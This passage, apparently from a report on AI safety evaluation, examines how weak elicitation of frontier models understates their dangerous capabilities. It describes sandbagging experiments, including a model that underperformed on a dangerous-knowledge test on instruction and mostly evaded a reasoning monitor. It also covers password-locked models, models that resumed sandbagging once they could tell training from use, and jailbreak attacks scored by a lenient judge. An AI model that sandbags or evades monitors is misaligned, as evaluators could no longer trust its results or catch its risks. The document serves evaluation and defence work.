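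A capture fraction near 0.67 is realistic for a weaker elicitor. In two of the prompt experiments, weaker writers' prompts produced 64% and 74% of the gain that the stronger targets got from their own prompts. The true fractions were probably lower, since the targets' own prompts may not have been the best possible. The fraction can be lower still for scaffolds. On OfficeQA, GPT-5.6 Terra's scaffolds produced less than 40% of the gain from Claude Opus 5's best ones, although Terra may well be stronger than the target.

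A weak elicitor that captures only a small fraction of a target model's hidden ability will seriously understate the model's dangerous capability if that hidden ability is large, but only slightly if it is small.

Weak elicitation can also hide how fast models are improving. In this example, the newer model has more capability to elicit, but the elicitor brings out a smaller share of it.

| Model | Without elicitation | Best achievable | Capture fraction | Measured score |
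|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 40% | 0.8 | 36% |
| Newer | 30% | 70% | 0.5 | 50% |

The best achievable score rises by 30 points, while the measured score rises by 14. If the danger threshold is 60%, a developer who extends the measured trend will expect the next model to cross it, at 64%, even though the current model's best achievable score has already crossed it.

### Why the newest model is the worst case

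The capture fraction could easily fall in this way if a developer tests each new model with the previous one. For the strongest model, the only equally strong elicitor is the model itself. Stronger elicitors will be available a few months later. The rising scores of unchanged targets in *HarnessOpt-Bench* suggest that developers decide whether to release a model when its capture fraction is lowest, though the size of the effect for a leading model is unknown.

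An evaluator who relies on an older model to elicit a new model's capabilities is using a weaker elicitor than users will have as soon as the new model is public. Anyone can then ask the new model to write its own prompts and scaffolds, unless its safeguards make it refuse.

A developer can avoid this problem by letting the new model elicit itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test close to this. Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. It worked in OpenAI's standard Codex scaffold, with web access and up to 64 subagents. Human experts supervised the runs for safety but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research.

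Astra built a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. The attack on the browser took 29 hours, and experts then found that the browser build Astra had used lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A test with a 24-hour limit would have recorded a failure on the browser, so even a very capable elicitor needs enough time.

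### Hacking, biology and the role of the verifier

Because more trials can replace skill only when something reliable scores them, the bias should be smaller in domains with a verifier.

Many hacking tests automatically check whether an attack succeeded. In ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges, the model must break into a remote machine and retrieve a newly generated flag. ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, automatically checks 16 stages of an attack, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. These partial results also make the elicitor's search easier. Anthropic used both benchmarks to test Claude Mythos 5.1.

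Scoring can go wrong even here. In SEC-bench Pro, a model must find a flaw and produce an input that triggers it. OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably identify which part of the program was at fault, and added an AI agent to check. ExploitGym also uses an agent to confirm that the attack exploited the intended flaw, so part of the scoring again depends on a model's judgement.

Biology is harder to test because no responsible evaluator would carry out the harmful act to see whether the model's help was good enough. Evaluators instead test related skills, such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure. Some of these tests have reliable answers. For example, OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations would affect the human protein SHP2 and scored the predictions against unpublished laboratory measurements.

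But the verifier covers only the substitute task, and people must still decide what score would indicate danger. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.60 for SHP2 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI also retired a DNA-design test that used another model's predictions as the correct answers, because it would become hard to tell whether a better score reflected skill or imitation of that model's mistakes.

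Refusals can lower biology scores too. OpenAI reports each score twice, once as measured and once with every refusal counted as a success, which gives a cautious upper estimate. It bases its thresholds for these four tests on the performance of human experts.

| Laboratory test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
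| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Whether Astra crosses the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. The adjustment for refusals probably overcorrects, since Astra would have got some of the refused questions wrong. But it doesn't correct for questions that Astra answered badly because of a poor prompt or scaffold.

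On the tests for more advanced biological threats, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests. It scored 0.35 on SHP2. On a test of which cells certain coronaviruses can enter, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.42 for the standard version. Refusals evidently did not keep those scores low, but a weak scaffold or too little computation could have.

The expected difference between domains is an inference from how search works, and the evidence is mixed. On PostTrainBench, TrainExplorer closed a smaller share of the gap on competition maths, where answers are easy to check, than on creative writing, where a judge scores the text. But its agents could use the benchmark's own scorer on every task, so the result does not show what happens without one. A direct test would use the same elicitors on hacking and biology tasks, with and without a reliable scorer.

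### What people could extract and what the model might do by itself

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper bound on what people could achieve with a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. *Generalisation-bounding elicitation* puts an upper bound on what the model might do by itself if something it encounters in use unlocks dangerous behaviour. For both purposes, the evaluator replaces the untrusted person or model with a stand-in at least as dangerous.

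To set an upper bound on what people could do with a model, a test has to match the elicitation real attackers can achieve, not reach the best achievable score. The model in the earlier example scores 46.8% with a capture fraction of 0.67. That test was strong enough if attackers can capture no more than 0.6, since they will reach at most 44%. If they can capture 0.8, they will reach 52%, and the test understated what they can do.

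The comparison therefore depends on who the attackers are. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger than the whole pool of lone terrorists and has more skilled members. Its failure would be much weaker evidence of what a well-funded state programme could do.

OpenAI's browser test shows that the two purposes can require different tests. The test measured what Astra could do alone, because experts could not advise it. OpenAI notes that human researchers usually direct such work, suggest where to look and stop the model from following dead ends. If Astra had failed, skilled attackers might still have succeeded with its help.

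A scaffold can make an extreme difference to the measured capability of a small model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) put a 1.2-billion-parameter model into a program that searched code for suspicious patterns, tried exploits from a hand-made collection and detected crashes. The combined system found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted. Without the hand-made parts, the model confirmed none of the nine by causing a crash, and cited the right line of code for two. The result for the whole system is the right one for estimating what an attacker could do, but it would greatly exaggerate what the model could do by itself. The test used only one piece of software, so the size of the effect may differ on other software.

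Evaluators who only match attackers' efforts can still underestimate what a model might do by itself. The model may perform worse in the test than in use, either because it is sandbagging or because nothing in the test brought out its best strategy. Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning can solve this only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, the training signal penalises it for doing so, and training then removes the behaviour.

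Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training will never correct the sandbagging.

Training does not penalise a model for holding back if the elicitor is too weak to produce or recognise better work. People can partly compensate for this weakness by spending a week on an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes. But training a model to imitate people can also hide its best strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to work like people could make them perform worse.

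OpenAI's results suggest that it is no longer safe to assume models are barely capable of targeted sandbagging, which was Redwood Research's view of earlier models. When researchers told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

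Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows what it can do but not whether it would do so without being told to. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by the model. Sandbagging also makes self-elicitation a weaker remedy, because a model could deliberately write itself a poor scaffold.

### Stronger elicitors after release

A test result can become outdated even if the model never changes. Better scaffolds and training methods let attackers draw out more of the model's capability, and attackers can use newer models to help elicit it. Redwood Research suggests forecasting these improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeated tests work as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it.

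A developer loses both options once it publicly releases the weights. The relevant capture fraction is then the highest that anyone will achieve while copies exist. In the first example, a rise from 0.67 to 0.75 would be enough to make the model dangerous. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) acknowledges the related problem that a model with public weights may be unable to pass the company's red-team tests, because fine-tuning can probably remove its safeguards easily.

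Riegler and colleagues cite an example of what later elicitation can achieve. AgentFlow, a system that searches for better scaffolds, used an open-weight model to look for flaws in a widely used browser. It found ten previously unknown flaws, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. Two were critical and let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox. The search used 192 GPUs for seven days, which is out of reach for most lone attackers but not for a well-funded group.

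They also report that one model's score on a set of 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. That spread overstates the likely bias, because a competent evaluator would not choose the worst scaffold. But an evaluator who tests a model before the best scaffold exists cannot use it.

### Reasons to expect a smaller bias

Newer models may need less elicitation. Developers now train them extensively on tasks with checkable results, which means much of the elicitation happens before any evaluator sees the model. Even in METR's 2024 measurements, OpenAI's training had raised GPT-4's score far more than METR's scaffold work did. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, so better elicitation could not have raised its score.

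A good starting scaffold also limits how much a weak elicitor can lower the result. If the model already scores 50% and could reach 60%, an elicitor that captures only half the difference makes the result five points too low. If the model started at 20%, the same elicitor would make the result 20 points too low. These arguments are strongest for software tasks, which resemble the tasks used in training, and weaker for long or unusual tasks whose results are hard to check.

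The bias also cannot change a decision that already assumes the highest level of capability. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest category, so a better elicitor could not have raised the rating. Weak elicitation matters when a developer concludes that a capability is absent, as OpenAI did for Critical biological capability, where the thresholds depend heavily on expert judgement.

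Other errors push scores up. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench partly reflects flaws that the model remembered from training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version with only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a protein test, some earlier versions of the model used a setting whose name included "single_true" to work out how many correct answers to expect.

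A lenient judge can make a harmless result look dangerous. Riegler and colleagues launched 225 automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, using prompts meant to get around its safety training. GPT-4o, as the judge, counted 40% as successful, often because Claude's refusals were well structured and looked like answers. One of the researchers read all of these responses and found no usable harmful content. Three automated graders with a stricter rubric rated about 2% to 12% as harmful. The exact rate depends on the standard, but GPT-4o's 40% was clearly too high.

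These upward errors add a term b to the formula:

measured score = s₀ + κ(s* − s₀) + b

In the first example, an upward error of 3.2 points would raise the score from 46.8% to the danger threshold. Developers cannot rely on such errors to cancel the effect of weak elicitation. Memorised answers mostly help on familiar tasks, while weak elicitation may hide success on hard, unfamiliar ones. Replacing a contaminated test with a fresh one removes the upward error but not the shortfall caused by weak elicitation.

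### What developers promise and report

Anthropic has changed its public commitments on elicitation several times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that an earlier version set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024 because specific methods can become outdated. A compute rule would not have guaranteed good elicitation, since a weak elicitor can waste a lot of compute.

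By May 2025, Anthropic had replaced the earlier requirement with a general commitment to show that its researchers could not elicit dangerous help even with resources comparable to those of realistic attackers. It would test models without their safety training and consider the effects of scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It also promised to forecast informally how much later elicitation would raise the scores. It would carry out a full reassessment once six months of new elicitation methods had accumulated, because nobody had a better way to measure their effect.

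That commitment was close to human-bounding elicitation, although it did not specify how strong a model must be if it acts as the elicitor. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has no such elicitation standard. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publish a risk report every three to six months. It says AI is developing too fast to specify the evaluations in advance. The new approach gives evaluators more freedom to adopt better methods, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether they have done enough.

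Vague commitments are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. Even a developer that combined the best commitments of all twelve would have scored 39%. These scores cover much more than elicitation, and they measure written promises rather than practice. But written promises are legally enforceable in some places. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though if the framework has no elicitation standard, the state has little to enforce on elicitation.

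Developers' reports on particular models are often more candid about the limits of elicitation. OpenAI says it tried several prompts and scaffolds on Astra where relevant, but that its results "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". It lists further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds as ways others might get more from the model, without estimating how much more.

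In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected. It based this partly on tests of the model's sabotage skills, but cautioned, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

When tests become too easy to tell models apart, developers may rely on staff opinion instead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's conclusion in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most relevant tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Their answers depended on what they had got from the model in their own work, so this measurement was also limited by how well they could elicit its capabilities.

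## Measuring and raising the limit

Evaluators need more than a single test to estimate how much the elicitor missed. They can compare elicitors of different strength on the same target, or hide an ability of known size in a model and measure how much of it the elicitor recovers. They can also improve the elicitation and leave a margin for what it still misses.

### Comparing elicitors of different strength

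The most direct experiment, suggested earlier for hard tasks, varies the elicitor and keeps the target, starting scaffold, search tasks, scorer and budget the same. It should include at least five elicitors, from clearly weaker than the target to the strongest available, including the target itself. The evaluator measures each elicitor's own score on the tasks under one common scaffold, then plots the target's final score against that elicitor's score.

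If the curve is still rising at the strongest elicitor, a better one would probably raise the score further. If it levels off earlier, more skilled elicitors probably won't raise the score. An evaluator with only a weaker elicitor would miss at least the difference between that elicitor's score and the highest score on the curve.

Lin and colleagues came close to this design when they gave seven elicitors the same instructions, starting scaffold, tasks and budget. Their result was nearly flat, but the elicitors' ranks changed greatly between kinds of task. Qwen3-235B produced the largest average gain of the seven on software repair, at 8.2 points, and the smallest on tool use, at 0.6. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison on several kinds of task.

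A plateau is evidence of a real limit, but not proof. Suppose a target could reach 70%, but the last 15 points depend on a technique that none of the elicitors knows. Five elicitors of increasing strength might bring the target to 40%, 50%, 54%, 55% and 55%, which would look like a limit at 55%. Models trained on similar data may well share such gaps in knowledge, and in Epoch AI's test two leading agents failed to reinvent a useful training method they had not seen. A human expert's scaffold or a method from a recent paper can reveal these gaps.

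A small budget can also produce a false plateau. In *HarnessTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for scaffolds that would help a small model pack circles into a fixed space. They tried 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 candidates per round. Over 15 rounds, the four smaller searches largely stopped improving, and the best of them scored 2.074. The search with 32 candidates kept improving and reached 2.515.

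The strongest available elicitor for the newest model is often that model itself, so the upper part of the curve is missing. An evaluator can run the full comparison on an older model and assume the new model's curve has a similar shape. That assumption is weakest when the new model has abilities the older one lacked.

### Hiding a known ability

An evaluator who tests for a planted ability knows how much there is to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest built on this idea. A red team of three or four researchers prepared five models, two of which were password-locked to hide part of their ability. A blue team of similar size had to identify the locked models without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

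The red team made both sandbagging models from Llama-3.3-70B. One, Cedar, imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only in hacking exercises, and its password was the number of spaces indenting its tool descriptions. Two of the harmless models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third, Yew, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that only made it look larger.

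The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and it classified one model correctly. It then had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and finished with two models classified correctly. The table includes tests that the researchers ran after the game.

| Method | Sandbagging models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
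| Varying the prompt | Cedar gained less than some harmless models, Oak gained 8 points on hacking | Some gained from irrelevant prompts |
| Fine-tuning on one worked example of the same task | Recovered all the hidden performance | Sometimes gained too, by 10 points in one case |
| Fine-tuning on an example of another task | Worked on Cedar, but not on Oak | The reference model also gained |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain |
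| Adding random noise to the weights | Small, unreliable gains | Not a reliable way to tell the two apart |

Fine-tuning on a single example raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The example therefore did more than undo the sandbagging, and Oak could score higher than it did with the password. Dividing the fine-tuning gain by the planted 13-point gap would give a capture fraction of 2.7, when the maximum should be 1. A planted ability shows whether an elicitor can recover at least that much, but it doesn't show the most the model can do.

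The blue team had no time to try this on Oak during the game. It had fine-tuned Oak on other tasks, seen no improvement in hacking, and lowered its estimate that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%.

The worked examples came from a Claude model that was stronger than the targets, so the result provides little evidence about weak elicitors. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which tends to select scores that are high by chance.

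Taylor and colleagues concluded that automated auditing agents "still suffer from severe limitations" and that people remained better at detecting sandbagging. The transcripts show some of those limitations. One agent accused a harmless model of sandbagging partly because its accuracy was 49.9%, which the agent read as a calculated attempt to look average. But the game did not test people against agents, and the people, who used agents throughout, got three of the five models wrong. The conclusion also concerns detection, and an evaluator who only wants the highest score can fine-tune every model without knowing which ones were sandbagging.

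### What later work has changed

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An auditing agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent had ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that used another model to write many varied prompts.

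Better tools did not always help. Some exposed useful evidence when tested separately, but the agent used them too little, could not pick out the relevant signals or failed to draw the right conclusion. The best tools helped a lot with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but little with models that had learned it from example conversations and then received the more thorough of two kinds of training in concealment. These results suggest that an agent can perform poorly because of its tools. They do not show how well agents recover hidden capabilities, because the experiments looked for behaviours, or whether a stronger agent would do better, because they used only one investigating model.

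*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 ICML paper, is more relevant to weak elicitors. The researchers trained models to sandbag on maths, science and programming, then tried to recover their full performance using only weaker models as supervisors. When the supervisor was moderately weaker, fine-tuning on its demonstrations recovered nearly all of the lost performance. When it was much weaker, demonstrations alone fell short, as they had with Llama 7B in the earlier password experiments, but adding reinforcement learning afterwards recovered the rest. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed because the models learned to exploit the weak supervisor's scoring.

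This is good evidence that a weak elicitor's skill doesn't have to limit the result if the training method is right. But the method depends on the target being unable to tell training from real use. When the models could tell, they performed well in training and went back to sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* adds that the tasks were short and had a single step. The sandbagging may also have been shallower than in a model that learned on its own to deceive.

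A planted ability that is too easy to recover makes any elicitor look good. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) propose that a useful test model should withhold answers only where its overseer would also fail, keep withholding them under elicitation, and still have the knowledge it is hiding. Without the last property, a failed elicitation is uninformative because the model may no longer have the knowledge. They built a model that knows of software flaws and conceals the ones a much weaker model would miss. It resisted repeated prompting by that weaker model better than earlier test models did, but only partly resisted further training. An evaluator who calibrates on older, easier models will probably overestimate the capture fraction.

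Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also try to recover hidden performance by switching off some of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity when prompts asked for honest answers and when they encouraged sandbagging. They then switched off the heads whose links to related heads had weakened most. In all four models they tested, this recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off randomly chosen heads. It lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

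The method doesn't require a skilled prompt writer, but it needs an honest run for comparison, which an evaluator may be unable to get from a model suspected of sandbagging. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also notes that anyone with the access to the weights that such techniques require can fine-tune the model, which already brings out hidden abilities. Internal methods may be more useful as an addition, since Niyigaba and colleagues also found that their signals improved existing elicitation techniques.

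### Letting the target elicit itself

Using the target as its own elicitor removes the difference in skill between the two. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, built a system that does this for software repair. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reads transcripts of its own failures and writes six successive revisions of its scaffold. The system keeps the best-scoring version, then trains the model's weights with reinforcement learning under that scaffold. The researchers ran two rounds, using tasks the model never solved in training as the search tasks for the next round.

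The same loop was also tried with the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 writing the scaffolds. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks. The model scored 57.8% before any changes.

| Who writes the scaffold | New scaffold only | New scaffold and trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.5% | 66.3% |

When only the scaffold changed, the target eliciting itself achieved 40% of the gain that Opus 4.8 did, though part of that difference may come from their different search methods. In the last column, both used the same loop and self-elicitation achieved 82% of Opus 4.8's gain, but much of the improvement in both rows came from reinforcement learning. Training the weights without changing the scaffold had already raised the average to 61.9%. An elicitor as strong as its target can therefore still leave some of the target's ability unused.

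The combined system also raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved at least once in eight attempts from 80.0% to 84.8%. Self-elicitation that includes training can therefore increase the number of different tasks a model solves, though the model became slightly less reliable on tasks it had always solved before.

All of this assumes that the target model cooperates. A sandbagging model could fail the tasks and write useless revisions. Because the system keeps only changes that raise the score, the model could not lower the result below its starting point. But the evaluator could not tell whether the model had no good ideas or was withholding them. The choice of search tasks makes this worse, since the tasks a sandbagging model deliberately fails would go back to the same model for repair.

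As a partial safeguard, the evaluator can run a trusted, weaker elicitor alongside the target, with the same budget, and keep the higher of the two scores. If the weaker elicitor scores clearly higher, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove sandbagging, because small models sometimes write better instructions than large ones by chance or through practice.

### Training the elicitor

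Evaluators can also make a trusted elicitor more skilled. In HarnessTTT, one copy of Qwen3.5-9B writes scaffolds and a second copy, whose weights never change, uses them. In each round the first copy writes 32 scaffolds, and the second runs one search with each, testing up to 20 solutions. The scores then serve as rewards for training the first copy. Over 20 rounds the system tries up to 640 scaffolds.

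Until the search reaches a published reference score u, it bases the reward on

g = (s − b)/(u − b)

where s is the best score under the new scaffold and b is the best score so far. Dividing by the remaining distance means that small improvements late in the search still count. The training also gives extra weight to the best scaffolds in each batch. That suits dangerous-capability tests, where rare successes matter.

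Ma and colleagues compared the trained elicitor with the starting scaffold and with an untrained elicitor that could revise scaffolds. Higher values are better in each row.

| Task | Starting scaffold | Untrained elicitor | Trained elicitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 1.478 | 2.370 | 2.636 |
| Hadamard (matrix construction) | 0.361 | 0.517 | 0.921 |
| AHC058 (programming contest, millions of points) | 134 | 563 | 714 |
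| EPLB (systems design) | 0.1265 | 0.1278 | 0.1272 |

Training the elicitor improved the result on 11 of 13 tasks, made no difference on one and made it slightly worse on EPLB. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, the system reached 0.380919, slightly better than the best human result of 0.380927.

The trained elicitor's scaffolds also helped five other models, including GPT-5.3 and GLM-5.2, which are almost certainly stronger than the 9B model. Average scores for all five rose by 1.2 to 13.4 points compared with the starting scaffold, and the models that used the new tools most gained the most. This is encouraging for evaluators who must use a weak elicitor, but each model had only one search.

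A stronger elicitor did not always help more. The researchers also trained a 27B elicitor, then used GPT-5.5 to continue the search with scaffolds from either this elicitor or the weaker one. The 27B elicitor's scaffolds led to better results on seven of 14 tasks, worse on four and equal on three. The comparison is confounded because the 27B elicitor tried fewer scaffolds per round and learned them with a larger target.

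Ma and colleagues state the main limit: "What the proposer can learn is bounded by what a harness can express." Their elicitor can change prompts, reusable instructions, tools, the code that runs between steps, and settings such as the step limit. Training makes the elicitor better at finding good scaffolds within that space, but it still can't elicit abilities that appear only after the target's weights change.

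The method also needs a scorer that gives credit for partial progress. When all the scaffolds in a group earn nearly the same score, the system skips the group because there is nothing to learn from it. This would happen in a hacking exercise that gives credit only for capturing the flag if every scaffold failed. The main results come from a single search per task, so it is unclear how much they would vary if the searches were repeated.

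### Experts, repeat tests and a safety margin

Human experts can supply ideas that a model lacks, and agents can try far more variations than a person can. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 71 people tried to provoke harmful behaviour from AI systems. With help from agents, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks. The study compared assisted people with unassisted ones, so it does not show how agents would have done alone.

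The participants often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. A human reviewer who does that adds little protection against a lenient automatic judge. Evaluators could ask experts to score a sample of attempts before seeing the agent's verdict.

Elicitors released after the first evaluation can raise the score of an unchanged target, as *HarnessOpt-Bench* found over eight months. To track this, the evaluator can repeat the test with newer elicitors while keeping the target, tasks, starting scaffold, budget and scorer the same. Each repeat then adds a point to the curve of score against elicitor strength. Some tasks should stay private, because a newer elicitor may have seen published solutions during training.

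A safety margin covers what the elicitor may have missed at the time of the decision. Earlier, the measured score m depended on the starting score s₀, the best achievable score s* and the capture fraction. If upward errors are negligible and the evaluator can defend a minimum capture fraction κ_min, then

s* ≤ s₀ + (m − s₀)/κ_min

Suppose a model starts at 20%, the danger threshold is 50%, and the elicitor captures at least half of the possible gain. If the measured score is 35%, the best achievable score could be as high as 50%. The evaluator should therefore treat any score of 35% or more as potentially dangerous.

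The formula fails when elicitation doesn't raise the score. If m equals s₀, it gives s* = s₀ for any positive κ_min, which implies that there is no more capability to elicit, even though a failed search can't show that. The evaluator also needs a fixed allowance, which can be estimated by retesting older models. If last year's model scored 36% at release and scores 44% with today's elicitors, the original test missed at least 8 points, and the allowance for the new model should be at least that large unless there is a good reason to lower it.

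The minimum capture fraction is harder to justify, because planted abilities may be too easy to recover and comparisons between elicitors measure the loss only against the best one tested. A margin based on either method should be large, particularly for the newest model.

### What a report should disclose

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. In *AuditBench*, the same investigating model succeeded in 22.3% of runs with one tool and 58.0% with another, so naming that model is not enough. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that an automated auditor's results can depend on the background material it receives. The starting program can also affect the score. On one mathematical problem, HarnessTTT reached 0.922 from its usual starting program and 0.930 from a stronger one after the same number of rounds.

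| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Elicitor | The model version, its coding program, tools and background documents, any human help, and its own score on the tasks compared with the target's |
| Budget | The number of candidates, attempts per task, tokens and hours, and whether the score was still rising at the end |
| Search space | Which of the prompt, tools, control flow and weights the elicitor could change |
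| Starting scaffold | The exact version, and the target's score with it before any changes |
| Scorer | Whether a program, a person or a model judged the attempts, how often it accepts wrong answers, and whether the final tasks were separate from the search tasks |

The report should also include searches that failed. The UK's AI Security Institute asks its researchers to share both negative and positive results internally, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat the same work. Publishing failed searches would also let outsiders see which techniques the evaluator tried and which ones an attacker might still find.
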